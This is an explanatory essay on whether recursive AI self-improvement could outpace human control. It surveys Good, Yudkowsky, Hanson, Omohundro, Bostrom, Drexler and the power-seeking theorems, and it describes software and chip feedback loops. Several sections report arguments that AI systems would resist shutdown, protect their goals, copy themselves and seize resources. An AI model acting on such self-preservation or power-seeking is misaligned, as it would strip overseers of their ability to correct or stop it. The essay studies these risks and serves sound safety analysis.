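# Could AI become a self-sustaining process that outpaces human power? The argument and its critics

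## What the claim says and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Some researchers expect this loop to carry AI past human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and then further, at a speed people could not match. By then AI systems would be making the improvements themselves, and people would no longer be able to steer or stop the process. Critics mostly accept that AI is improving fast, but they doubt that the improvement will sustain itself for long, or that a very capable AI would escape the control of companies, courts and governments.

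*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives several reasons why such a loop might be extremely dangerous. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than it sped up safety research or public understanding. Large jumps from one model to the next would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. A single AI with aims its makers never intended could corrupt every successor it helped to design. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals might also make its lead permanent.

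### Good's argument of 1965

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, proposed a mechanism. He sketched it in 1959 and published the version most often cited today in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965).

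The argument starts from a definition. An ultraintelligent machine, for Good, is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". With its unstated steps filled in, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine therefore designs machines better than people do, and can produce one better than itself, since people designed it.
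4. The new machine is a better designer still, so the step repeats.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good defended the first premise against a practical objection. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no reason to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. He gave no calculation to support the factor of two. The guess still matters because it implies that human intelligence is not a special point on the scale, so a builder who reached it would have little reason to stop and not much further to go.

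The weak point in Good's argument is the repeated improvement. His premises establish that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how quickly. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 110, and the next two score 115 and 117.5, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine improves on its designer, but none ever reaches 120. An explosion requires gains that are sustained from one generation to the next, or generations that get shorter, and the definition of ultraintelligence guarantees neither.

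Good was hopeful. He opened his paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he estimated its value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain". He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of the passage often omit this condition, although the question of human power depends on it. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the error is evidence against his timing more than against the logic of the loop.

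### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Good had written about machines designing other machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, restated the argument more generally, as a claim about optimisation processes. An optimisation process is anything that reliably steers the world towards a small set of outcomes, such as natural selection or a planning program. Natural selection produced human brains, but those brains did not improve natural selection. People then invented writing, science and computers, but their brains stayed much the same. In both cases, the products did little to improve the process that made them. An AI that could rewrite its own design would be different, because every improvement to it would also make it better at improving itself. Yudkowsky therefore thought that one system might very quickly outpace the rest of the world, an event he nicknamed "foom".

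The economist Robin Hanson disputed this with Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, and in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts and the transcript, and its abstract describes whether one AI could drive the explosion alone as an area of particular contention. Hanson did not deny that intelligent machines could transform the economy, but he argued that a firm or a city gets richer mostly by using improvements that other people have made, and that it sells or leaks its own improvements in return. A project that became unusually good at one part of AI design would still depend on outsiders for most of the other parts, and those outsiders would soon copy or buy what it had found. In his view, the whole economy would speed up more or less together, and no single system would race ahead.

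Eighteen years later, neither picture fits neatly. No leading AI resembles a lone program editing its own code. Frontier models come from large companies that buy chips, power and data from many others, which supports Hanson's view. But a company can now assemble many contributors in-house. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, about a system of 10,000 AI agents that had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The agents produced 130 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). In *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) equated this to some 4,000 years of one person's full-time thinking. If thousands of copies can divide up research and share results inside one firm, growth could need many contributors without needing independent ones. Hanson's point still holds for what the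 firm cannot make itself, above all chips and electricity.

Jane Street scheduled a sequel to its debate for October 2026 in San Francisco, with four new speakers: Daniel Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla. Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, and Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also argued the matter on Patel's podcast in November. Their dispute was narrower than the one in 2008. It was about whether AI systems can make something like ten years of progress in six months through better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of data. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it at over 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Both agreed that the difference was not huge, and that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

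### The five links

The full argument goes from better machines to the loss of human power in five steps. The conclusion depends on all five, and critics differ on which step they think fails.

1. *AI is an optimiser.* It steers towards particular outcomes, and more capable AI does so more effectively. The nearest objection comes from writers who doubt that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, counts Nunn and Prinz among them. If ability is a bundle of unrelated skills, there may be no single quantity for the process to raise.

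2. *AI's output improves AI.* In a modest form this already happens: researchers have used AI to find better training methods, to speed up the matrix multiplications on which neural networks run, and to write the code of new systems. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and others reject the strong form, in which AI takes over the research, because they doubt that machines will attain general intelligence of any meaningful degree.

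3. *The loop is strong enough to keep accelerating.* Much of the current dispute falls here. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and attacks only the growth that is supposed to follow. Erdil's low estimate is a doubt about the same link. So is the position of the technologist Ramez Naam, who argued in September 2026 that no explosion is imminent, according to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

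4. *The ceiling lies far above human ability.* The philosopher David Chalmers considered a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. A loop could be fierce at first and still run out of room well short of this. Thorstad compares it with world population, which grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century and is now heading for a plateau. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also allows for an upper limit, but points out that it might lie many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

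5. *Ability becomes power that institutions cannot check.* Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejects this link. In Bankless' *AI DEBATE*, a podcast discussion with Kokotajlo, he contended that AI is powerful but ultimately controllable, and slow to reshape society. Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky has force here too, since a system that must trade with many others of similar strength has less chance of overpowering them all.

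An objection to one step in the argument does not refute the others. For example, Narayanan's case for control does not depend on a low ceiling on AI's abilities, and Thorstad's doubts about growth would be little reassurance if AI of roughly human ability were enough to overwhelm institutions.

### Three claims that often run together

Much public argument about recursive self-improvement is confused because people use the phrase to mean different things. Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, use it to mean a threshold beyond which AI systems could improve themselves without human intervention. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it to the whole range from humans doing almost all of the work of improving AI to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. The broader usage has the advantage of including the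 weak form already under way without assuming where the process leads.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI capability grow at a rapidly rising rate. Superintelligence is a level of ability at which AI far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, which is close to what Good meant by ultraintelligence. AI could reach that level slowly, without an explosion, and an explosion could end before AI reached it.

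With these terms defined, we can distinguish three claims. The mildest is that AI speeds up AI research. For example, if AI writes a laboratory's code and runs its tests, an advance that used to take a year might take six months. Research would then be twice as fast, and would stay at that speed if the next generation of tools added nothing more. The second claim is that progress accelerates without further human effort, because each generation of AI makes the next advance faster or larger. Evidence for the first claim is only weak evidence for the second, since a one-time increase in speed need not lead to further increases.

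The third claim is that humans lose control. It does not follow from the second, because a machine far cleverer than its makers might still help them to govern it, as Good's condition about docility shows. It also does not require the second. People could hand over decisions to AI bit by bit, during decades of steady progress, and then find that they could not take them back. The economist Noah Smith has come to doubt that discussions of AI safety should centre on the intelligence explosion, although almost all those he hears in San Francisco do.

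Kokotajlo combines the three claims in one forecast but judges each separately, so a reader can accept his first judgement and reject the other two. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, though he admits some uncertainty. In the account that Patel published, he also expects people to lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially.

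### How a modern model is built

What the loop could speed up depends on how people make AI now. Good partly anticipated current methods in 1965, when he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that would learn from experience through "positive and negative reinforcement", much as a child does. Today's leading models are neural networks, and reinforcement is one stage of their training.

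A neural network is a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is noise. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have the network predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because these help it predict the text.

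The resulting network can continue a text, but it needs post-training to become a useful assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and receives a score for each attempt. The score may come from running tests on a program, checking the answer to a mathematical problem, or, for an essay, using a second model that has learned to predict human ratings. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method works best where checking is easy and reliable, and much of the later argument about which kinds of research AI can take over depends on this.

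Once training ends, developers normally freeze the weights. They can still get better results from the model by letting it work longer on a problem. Brown told Patel that on practically any test of reasoning, models do better the longer they think before answering. Since a single model can take only one step at a time, developers also run many copies side by side. This loses some efficiency because each copy works with only part of the problem.

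All of this uses compute, the computing capacity available to a developer, which is divided among the large training run, serving customers and experiments. Researchers rarely know beforehand whether a new network design, data mixture or scoring method will help, so they test it on small models and repeat the promising trials at a larger scale, where some of the gains vanish. Good ideas let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, but testing them also uses compute, so a laboratory with unlimited ideas could still be limited by its computing capacity.

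In practice, therefore, self-improvement usually means models doing the work of research staff on the next model: writing training code, preparing data, and choosing and running experiments. It seldom means a model altering its own weights while it runs. The benchmark PostTrainBench measures one part of this work by giving an AI system a model with public weights and scoring how much the system can improve it through post-training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 9.9% in September 2025. By August 2026, Locus, a system built by the company Intology around Anthropic's later model Opus 5, scored 44.7%, against 34.1% for Opus 5 without the extra software, according to Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. With more compute, the models that Locus trained, taken together, scored higher across the benchmark's tests than the official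 version of Qwen3-1.7B that human developers had tuned to follow instructions. However, Qwen3-1.7B is very small by current standards, and people had already done the pretraining.

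## In what sense AI is an optimiser

The first step in the argument is that AI is an optimiser. To engineers, optimising means finding the values that make some quantity as large or as small as possible. The argument depends on a broader sense that also covers natural selection and perhaps a company. Two writers have tried to define this sense exactly, and their definitions differ in ways that matter later.

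### Counting bits

Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), proposed to measure an optimisation process by the size of the target it hits. The calculation needs a ranking of outcomes from best to worst and a list of the outcomes that were possible:

optimisation in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

Each extra bit halves the number of outcomes in the target. A process that reaches the single best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits, and one that lands anywhere in the best 256 scores 2.

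The score depends heavily on which outcomes count as possible. If an AI system finds the best of 1,024 possible settings for a training run, it scores 10 bits. If an engineer excludes half of those settings because they crash the run at once, the score falls to 9 bits. If a colleague instead counts 1,048,576 settings, most of which nobody would try, and the system's choice is still the best, the score rises to 20 bits, although the system found the same setting by the same search. Where some outcomes are more likely than others, the analyst also needs their probabilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, takes these from a default distribution, which represents beliefs about what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action. An outcome that was certain to happen anyway then scores zero.

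The ranking can also be abused. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of one in 2³⁰, so someone could look at the result, imagine a mind that wanted exactly that sequence, and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky answered that attributing a goal is justified only if it shortens the total description of what we observe. Stating the goal "this exact sequence" takes as long as listing the flips, so it doesn't shorten the description.

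Readers of the post also objected that the measure ignores how many attempts a process needed and seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem. Another objection was that wealth and power also allow people to reach unlikely outcomes. A rich company with mediocre staff might outscore a brilliant inventor with no money. The measure therefore mixes capability with power, and the argument about AI depends on distinguishing them. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as *efficient* optimisation across many domains, not as a number of bits, and he conceded that nobody could calculate exact scores for most real problems. The measure gives "a stronger optimiser" a precise meaning when people agree beforehand on the possible outcomes and their ranking, as in a board game, but it cannot give a single number for the progress of AI as a whole.

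### Recovering from disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, and continues to do so after a disturbance. The larger set is called the basin of attraction.

His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two by minimising (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. At each step, the program calculates the slope of this expression, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from its estimate of x. Starting from x = 1, the slope is −4 and the next estimate is 1.004. After many steps, the estimate settles at 1.41421. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the program eventually returns to the same answer. Most software would crash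 or give a wrong result after such interference.

The basin is smaller than Flint assumes. Flint treats every number the computer can store as a valid starting point, but the program converges to minus the square root of two from −1, and from 100 it overshoots by larger and larger steps, so the estimate diverges. Every optimising system's basin has an edge, and Flint writes that a system pushed beyond it "dies".

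The definition also covers builders working on a house, who will replace a wall if someone removes it overnight. It excludes billiard balls, which come to rest somewhere else after a nudge, and a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push. The two definitions can classify a bottle cap differently. The cap keeps water in a small region that the molecules would be unlikely to occupy by chance, so a measure based on improbability might count it as an optimiser. But nothing brings back a drop that escapes, so the definition that covers the builders excludes the cap.

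Flint adds that systems differ in retargetability, his term for how easily someone can change a system's target. Altering a few numbers in a robot's memory can send it to a different destination, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

By this standard, some AI is not an optimiser. A network that identifies faces in a photograph computes one answer and stops. An AI agent, meaning a model that runs in a loop and uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser, fits the standard much better. If someone deletes a file the agent needs, it can read the error message, rebuild the file and still reach the intended result.

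### The training procedure, the model and the industry

When people call AI an optimiser, they may mean the procedure that trains a model, the trained model itself, or the industry that produces models.

The training procedure is clearly an optimiser. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce prediction error or raise scores. If a fault scrambled a small share of the weights halfway through training, later adjustments would normally bring the error down again.

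The trained model is separate from the process that trained it. Once developers freeze its weights, nothing inside it is still reducing the training error, and whether it steers towards anything depends on what the weights do. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that discussions of AI safety often miss this distinction. In reinforcement learning, rewards only guide the adjustment of the weights, and the agent does not accumulate rewards as a person accumulates money. For example, researchers who train one agent on several Atari games cannot simply add up the scores, because the scales differ. They have to keep adjusting the scores so that each game provides a useful training signal.

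The AI industry consists of companies, researchers, models, chips and investors' money. It keeps the methods and models that perform well or sell, and drops the others. It also recovers from disturbance. If one laboratory closed, competitors would hire its staff and serve its customers. All this can happen without any single mind holding the aim. Flint makes the same point about a tree, which grows towards its full size and can sprout again from a stump, although no one part of it does the optimising.

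Some bad arguments depend on confusing the training procedure, the model it produces and the AI industry. "Training maximises reward, so the model wants reward" treats a property of the procedure as a property of the model. "Nobody can stop AI progress, so AI will resist being stopped" treats a property of the industry as a property of the model.

### Why different goals may lead to the same means

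Suppose a model, or some successor to it, does pursue a goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that its behaviour would be partly predictable, whatever the goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the published version of a talk, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources.

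He derived these "basic AI drives" in steps. A system that improves its own algorithms performs better at everything it does afterwards, so self-improvement serves almost any goal. But a faulty change could alter the system's goal, and it would then work against its present aim for the rest of its existence. It therefore has reason to study itself, state its goals precisely and protect them from change. A robot built to win games can't win them once it is switched off, so it also has reason to protect itself. Space, time, energy and matter help with nearly every goal, which gives a system reason to acquire them.

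Omohundro also expected such systems to become more consistent over time. An agent might prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it pays a dollar for each move to a city it prefers, three moves will bring it back to where it started, three dollars poorer. A system that can inspect its own design would have reason to remove such inconsistencies. Once fully consistent, it would act as if it were maximising a utility function, a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is.

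The best-known version of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The superintelligent will* (2012) pairs two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very clever machine need not have humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful to all of them. These intermediate goals include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

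*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) identifies a gap in the convergence thesis. Even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent may not pursue it. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe must also establish the stronger claim that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad's objection is less reassuring about an agent with few competing concerns, such as Omohundro's chess robot.

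Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test the thesis, asking what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found some biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving its present desires and having more choices later. But he did not find that the agent would be more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources. On this analysis, Bostrom was right that agents would tend to protect their goals, but most of the other items on his list need further assumptions about what the agent wants.

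AI companies already instruct models to improve AI, so recursive self-improvement can happen without any of these drives. The drives matter more for whether people could redirect or stop the process.

### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) presented a mathematical result about power-seeking that assumes no human-like motives. They were answering critics, who have often suspected that talk of power-seeking machines merely projects human ambition onto software.

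Their setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world made of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

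POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the largest total reward obtainable from state s, γ sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent did not choose where it began. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state for ever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states can choose the one with the higher reward, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

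The theorem compares two actions. It assumes that the options behind one include a relabelled copy of the options behind the other, and that the agent can reach each set of options only through its own action. For any reward function, among all the ways of shuffling its values across the states, at least as many favour the action with more options as favour the other. This is what the paper means by "most reward functions".

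A related result covers shutdown. Suppose an agent maximises its long-run average reward and can end up in one of four resting states: "off", A, B or C. Four different rewards can be distributed among these states in 24 ways. "Off" receives the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent does best by avoiding shutdown in the other 18, or three-quarters. Turner and colleagues proved that this share is at least half for a small environment of this kind, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised the bound to three-quarters. The share can be much higher when there are more resting states. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for the video-game character Pac-Man to die immediately.

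The original theorem assumes a finite world and an agent that can see the world's full state and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They also conjecture, without proving it, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The 2022 paper drops the requirement of optimality and relies on retargetability, the property Flint described. If changing a parameter can point a decision procedure at many different targets, most of those targets will lead it to keep its options open.

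Neither theorem gives the probability that training will produce a power-seeking model. Both give every shuffle equal weight, whereas developers choose rewards with care and training favours some behaviours over others. Turner has since criticised the first paper for treating reward as a trained agent's goal, which is the confusion between procedure and product described above.

Thorstad adds a counterexample that replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which is hard to believe, or a count of reward functions is a poor guide to what a sensible agent would do. He also points out that when someone helps an old lady across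 the street, it is not just luck that they don't rob her, even if many rearrangements of their values would lead them to. Upbringing made some values far more likely than others, and training may do the same for a model. The theorem does refute the claim that power-seeking is only a human quirk, but how likely it is to appear in an AI depends on training.

### Capable systems without goals of their own

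Language models are a difficult case for the older arguments, because much of their behaviour looks nothing like that of Omohundro's robot. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, questions Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people should reason about advanced AI as though it had desires. A fair test is Yudkowsky's rule about coin flips, under which this reasoning is justified when it predicts behaviour better than a plain description does. It works well for a chess program, which can be expected to win even though its individual moves are hard to predict, but adds little for a model that translates a sentence.

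Translation is also Drexler's favourite example. In *Reframing Superintelligence* he pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task, budget and duration. A translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and greater intelligence would improve the translation without enlarging the goal. Acquiring resources or resisting shutdown would be wasted effort. Drexler used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to support his own view, arguing that if any level of intelligence can serve any goal, then superintelligence can serve small ones. He accepted that a feedback loop was possible, because developing new services is itself a service. AI could therefore speed up AI research "recursively", with no single agent improving itself.

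The same general model can now translate, write software and plan a project, so the idea of a separate system for each service, which was natural in 2019, is out of date. The model is limited less often by its range of abilities than by the instructions and permissions a user gives it, which the user can change in a minute.

Drexler restated his case in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (November 2025), which compares the forces that shape AI with those that shaped animals. Animals that fail to preserve themselves leave no offspring, so evolution built survival into everything animals do. Training selects weights that perform well on tasks and does not score the system's own continued existence. Drexler therefore expects "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He argues that AI is better compared to dogs and cattle, which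 people bred to be useful. This does not make AI safe, since systems bred to please people could flatter them and weaken their judgement.

Thorstad offers a small piece of evidence on the same side. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, giving moral reasons. The answer shows that the model could recognise an absurd reading of an instruction, which machines in older thought experiments fail to do. It is weaker evidence of how the model would act, because nothing is at stake in a hypothetical question and a long task may reward a different choice.

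### What long tasks reward

The strength of Drexler's case depends on the tasks that developers train models to do. Training a model to predict the next token does little to make it steer anything. But developers also want agents that can complete projects lasting hours or days, and they train for this by scoring the final result. Suppose a model hits an error while repairing a large program. An attempt in which it tries a different approach and checks its work until the tests pass scores higher than one in which it stops at the error, so the training algorithm makes that behaviour more likely. This training therefore rewards recovery from disturbance, which Flint treats as the mark of an optimising system.

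Drexler largely accepts the mechanism. In a footnote to the 2025 essay, he agrees that reinforcement learning, imitation of goal-directed people in the training text, some design choices and economic pressure can each lead to goal-directed or even self-preserving behaviour. He calls this "contingent agency" because it arises from particular conditions that developers could change. He notes that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all.

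Results from 2026 show how far the conditions have already changed. The OpenAI system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem kept thousands of agents working towards one result for more than three days. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI systems can improve another model, scores more than quadrupled within a year. Such work involves planning, running experiments and dropping approaches that fail. These systems are still "responsive" in the sense that people chose their goals, but within a task they steer persistently towards a distant target.

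That is enough for a limited version of instrumental convergence. An agent that loses its compute halfway through a four-day project will not finish, so staying in operation and keeping its resources are useful to it for those four days. Drexler would reply that the usefulness ends with the task, and that designers can limit an agent's authority and budget. Both points are sound, but these safeguards weaken as tasks grow longer and broader. An agent told to keep a company profitable, unlike one told to translate a sentence, never reaches a natural end to its task. Drexler himself warned in 2019 that an AI system with internet access and the objective of moving money into certain accounts might find that crashing a power grid raises the value of a financial bet.

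Today's best agents are therefore optimisers in Flint's sense while they work on a task, and developers have strong reasons to make them more so. But neither benchmark scores nor solved problems show that a model has a goal of its own that it carries from one task to the next.

### What "self-sustaining" would require

A process can sustain itself in one respect and depend on outsiders in another. The chain reaction in a nuclear power station is self-sustaining, because each round of fission triggers the next, but it stops when the operators insert the control rods. Similarly, each generation of AI might produce the next advance while people still supplied the electricity and could cut it off. To outpace human power, the process would also have to continue without people's help and despite their opposition.

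No system meets this standard absolutely because, as Flint observes, any system in a sealed box eventually runs out of energy and decays. We therefore have to specify what a system may draw from outside and for how long. A tree needs sunlight, water and soil, but it gathers them itself, repairs its own damage and needs nobody's permission. In 2020 Flint thought that no man-made system could collect and use resources as flexibly as a tree. Four requirements follow from this comparison, and an individual agent and the industry around it meet them to very different degrees.

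| Requirement | An AI agent | The AI industry, including its people |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its direction without new instructions | Only within a task that someone has set | Yes, because managers and investors keep setting targets |
| Obtains its own supplies | No, the developer or customer provides compute | Largely, through revenue and investment |
| Repairs and replaces its parts | Software only | Yes, through engineers and suppliers |
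| Continues when someone tries to stop it | Not normally, since an operator can end the process | It would survive the loss of any one company |

The industry does well only because it includes people, who decide what to build, sign the contracts, run the chip factories and maintain the power lines. AI is taking over some of this work, especially writing code and running experiments, and with each task it takes over, the process needs human cooperation for one fewer. The physical tasks are the furthest from automation. An AI system that had fully automated its own research would still stop within hours if the electricity failed and nobody restored it.

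## The loops by which AI improves AI

An AI system can help its successor by improving the software, by improving the chips, or by making more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats these as separate feedback loops because they replace different workers and run at very different speeds.

In the software loop, AI does the work of a laboratory's research staff. In the chip-design loop, it also does the intellectual work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print the circuits. In the full loop, robots also do the physical work of mining materials and of building and running the factories and their power supply. Each loop produces a more capable model or more copies of the same one, which then do the next round of research.

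| Loop | What AI works on | What comes out | Slowest steps today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data, agent tools | More ability from the same chips | Training a new leading model: about three months |
| Chip design | Circuits, manufacturing methods, chip-making machines | More computing per chip | Fitting new methods into factories: months; making enough new chips: up to a year |
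| Full | Factories, power supply, robots | More chips | Building a chip factory: years |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and the laboratories that want to automate it can record their own staff at work to produce training data. Chip technology is harder to automate because much of the expertise sits in other companies, where it passes from master to apprentice, and many hardware experiments need a physical test. Building factories needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced slowly. The loops also reinforce each other. New chips allow new software that exploits them, so a software loop that has slowed can speed up again.

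### The software loop at work

AI already contributes to several steps of the software loop. *vibe research*, a blog post from March 2026, describes autoresearch, a small experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits the single file of code that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes on one graphics chip (GPU), and keeps the edit only if the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. Then it tries another edit. It could run up to 288 experiments a day.

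The post likens the results more to an automated search for good settings than to scientific discovery. It pokes fun at an edit that changed the random seed from 42 to 137. The seed only determines which random numbers a run uses, so a better score from a new seed is luck and would not carry over to a larger model.

Other work makes existing models run faster. A chip carries out each operation of a neural network by following a short low-level program called a kernel, which splits up the arithmetic and moves numbers in and out of memory. A better kernel lets the same chip run more copies of a model without further training. In July 2026 OpenAI and the chip designer AMD presented joint work on this kind of software. Their announcement lists OpenAI's coding agent Codex among the tools that help write GPU code (StorageNewsletter, 2026). It also says the improvements benefit other developers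 who use AMD's chips, which is the kind of leakage Hanson expected.

AI improved training methods in 2016 and matrix multiplication in 2022, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Each improvement came from a system that people had built for that one problem, whereas a single coding agent in 2026 can work on both training code and kernels.

### From an idea to a stronger research agent

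Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would write better programs if it were trained on programmers' corrections as well as their finished code. She asks an agent to test this. Over hours or days, the agent collects the data, writes the code to prepare it, and trains several small models, some with the corrections and some without. If the models trained with the corrections do better, she decides whether the idea deserves a larger and more expensive trial.

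If the idea survives, it joins dozens of others in the plan for the next large training run. Managers decide when to start the run and how much compute to give it. The run lasts about three months, during which agents can watch for faults and restart failed machines. After post-training and safety tests, people decide whether the company's own staff may use the new model. If they approve it, the model replaces the old agent, completing one turn of the loop. The next researcher with an idea then has a better assistant, partly because of the data about corrections.

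OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers work, describes the same division of labour. It likens the company's current system to a research intern that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People do a shrinking share of the work, but they still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The loop cannot continue without these decisions.

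Faster agents shorten only part of each turn of the loop. If the preparation takes three months and the training run another three, agents that prepare ten times as fast cut the turn from six months to about 3.3. To go much faster, a laboratory has to shorten the training run or find improvements that don't need one, such as better kernels or post-training. In post-training, the researcher could use her data to adjust the existing model. Davidson and colleagues think a laboratory could implement and test some improvements of this kind in a day.

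### Why the fastest loops run dry

In the shortest loop, an AI agent improves the software around its model without changing the model itself. This software stores the agent's notes, runs its code, and controls when it checks an answer or tries again. A coding agent can rewrite the software, test the new version within minutes, and then use it to write the next. The gains can be large. Software of this kind, for example, gave Locus its lead over plain Opus 5 on PostTrainBench.

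But better tools only help the model do what it is already capable of. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks. In 25 of them it loses track of its files or stops before testing its work, and in the other 15 the model never thinks of an approach that would succeed. Perfect tools would raise the score from 60 to 85. The last 15 failures come from the weights, which the agent has not changed. It also relies on those weights to judge how to improve the tools, so it will tend to overlook the same kinds of flaw in each new version. Since it fixes the easiest faults first, later rewrites bring smaller gains even before it reaches 85.

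Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that selected post-training enhancements, a category that includes such tools, improved models as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would. They expect good enhancements to run low eventually, after which the time needed to train a new model would limit how fast AI improves.

Autoresearch has a similar limit. The small language model that the agent improves never becomes good enough to replace the agent, so the agent is no more capable at its thousandth edit than at its first. The gains can compound only if they reach the model that does the research. A laboratory can arrange this by training the next model on the agent's successful attempts. The fast loop then supplies the slower one with data, and a new model can make good use of tools that its predecessor handled badly.

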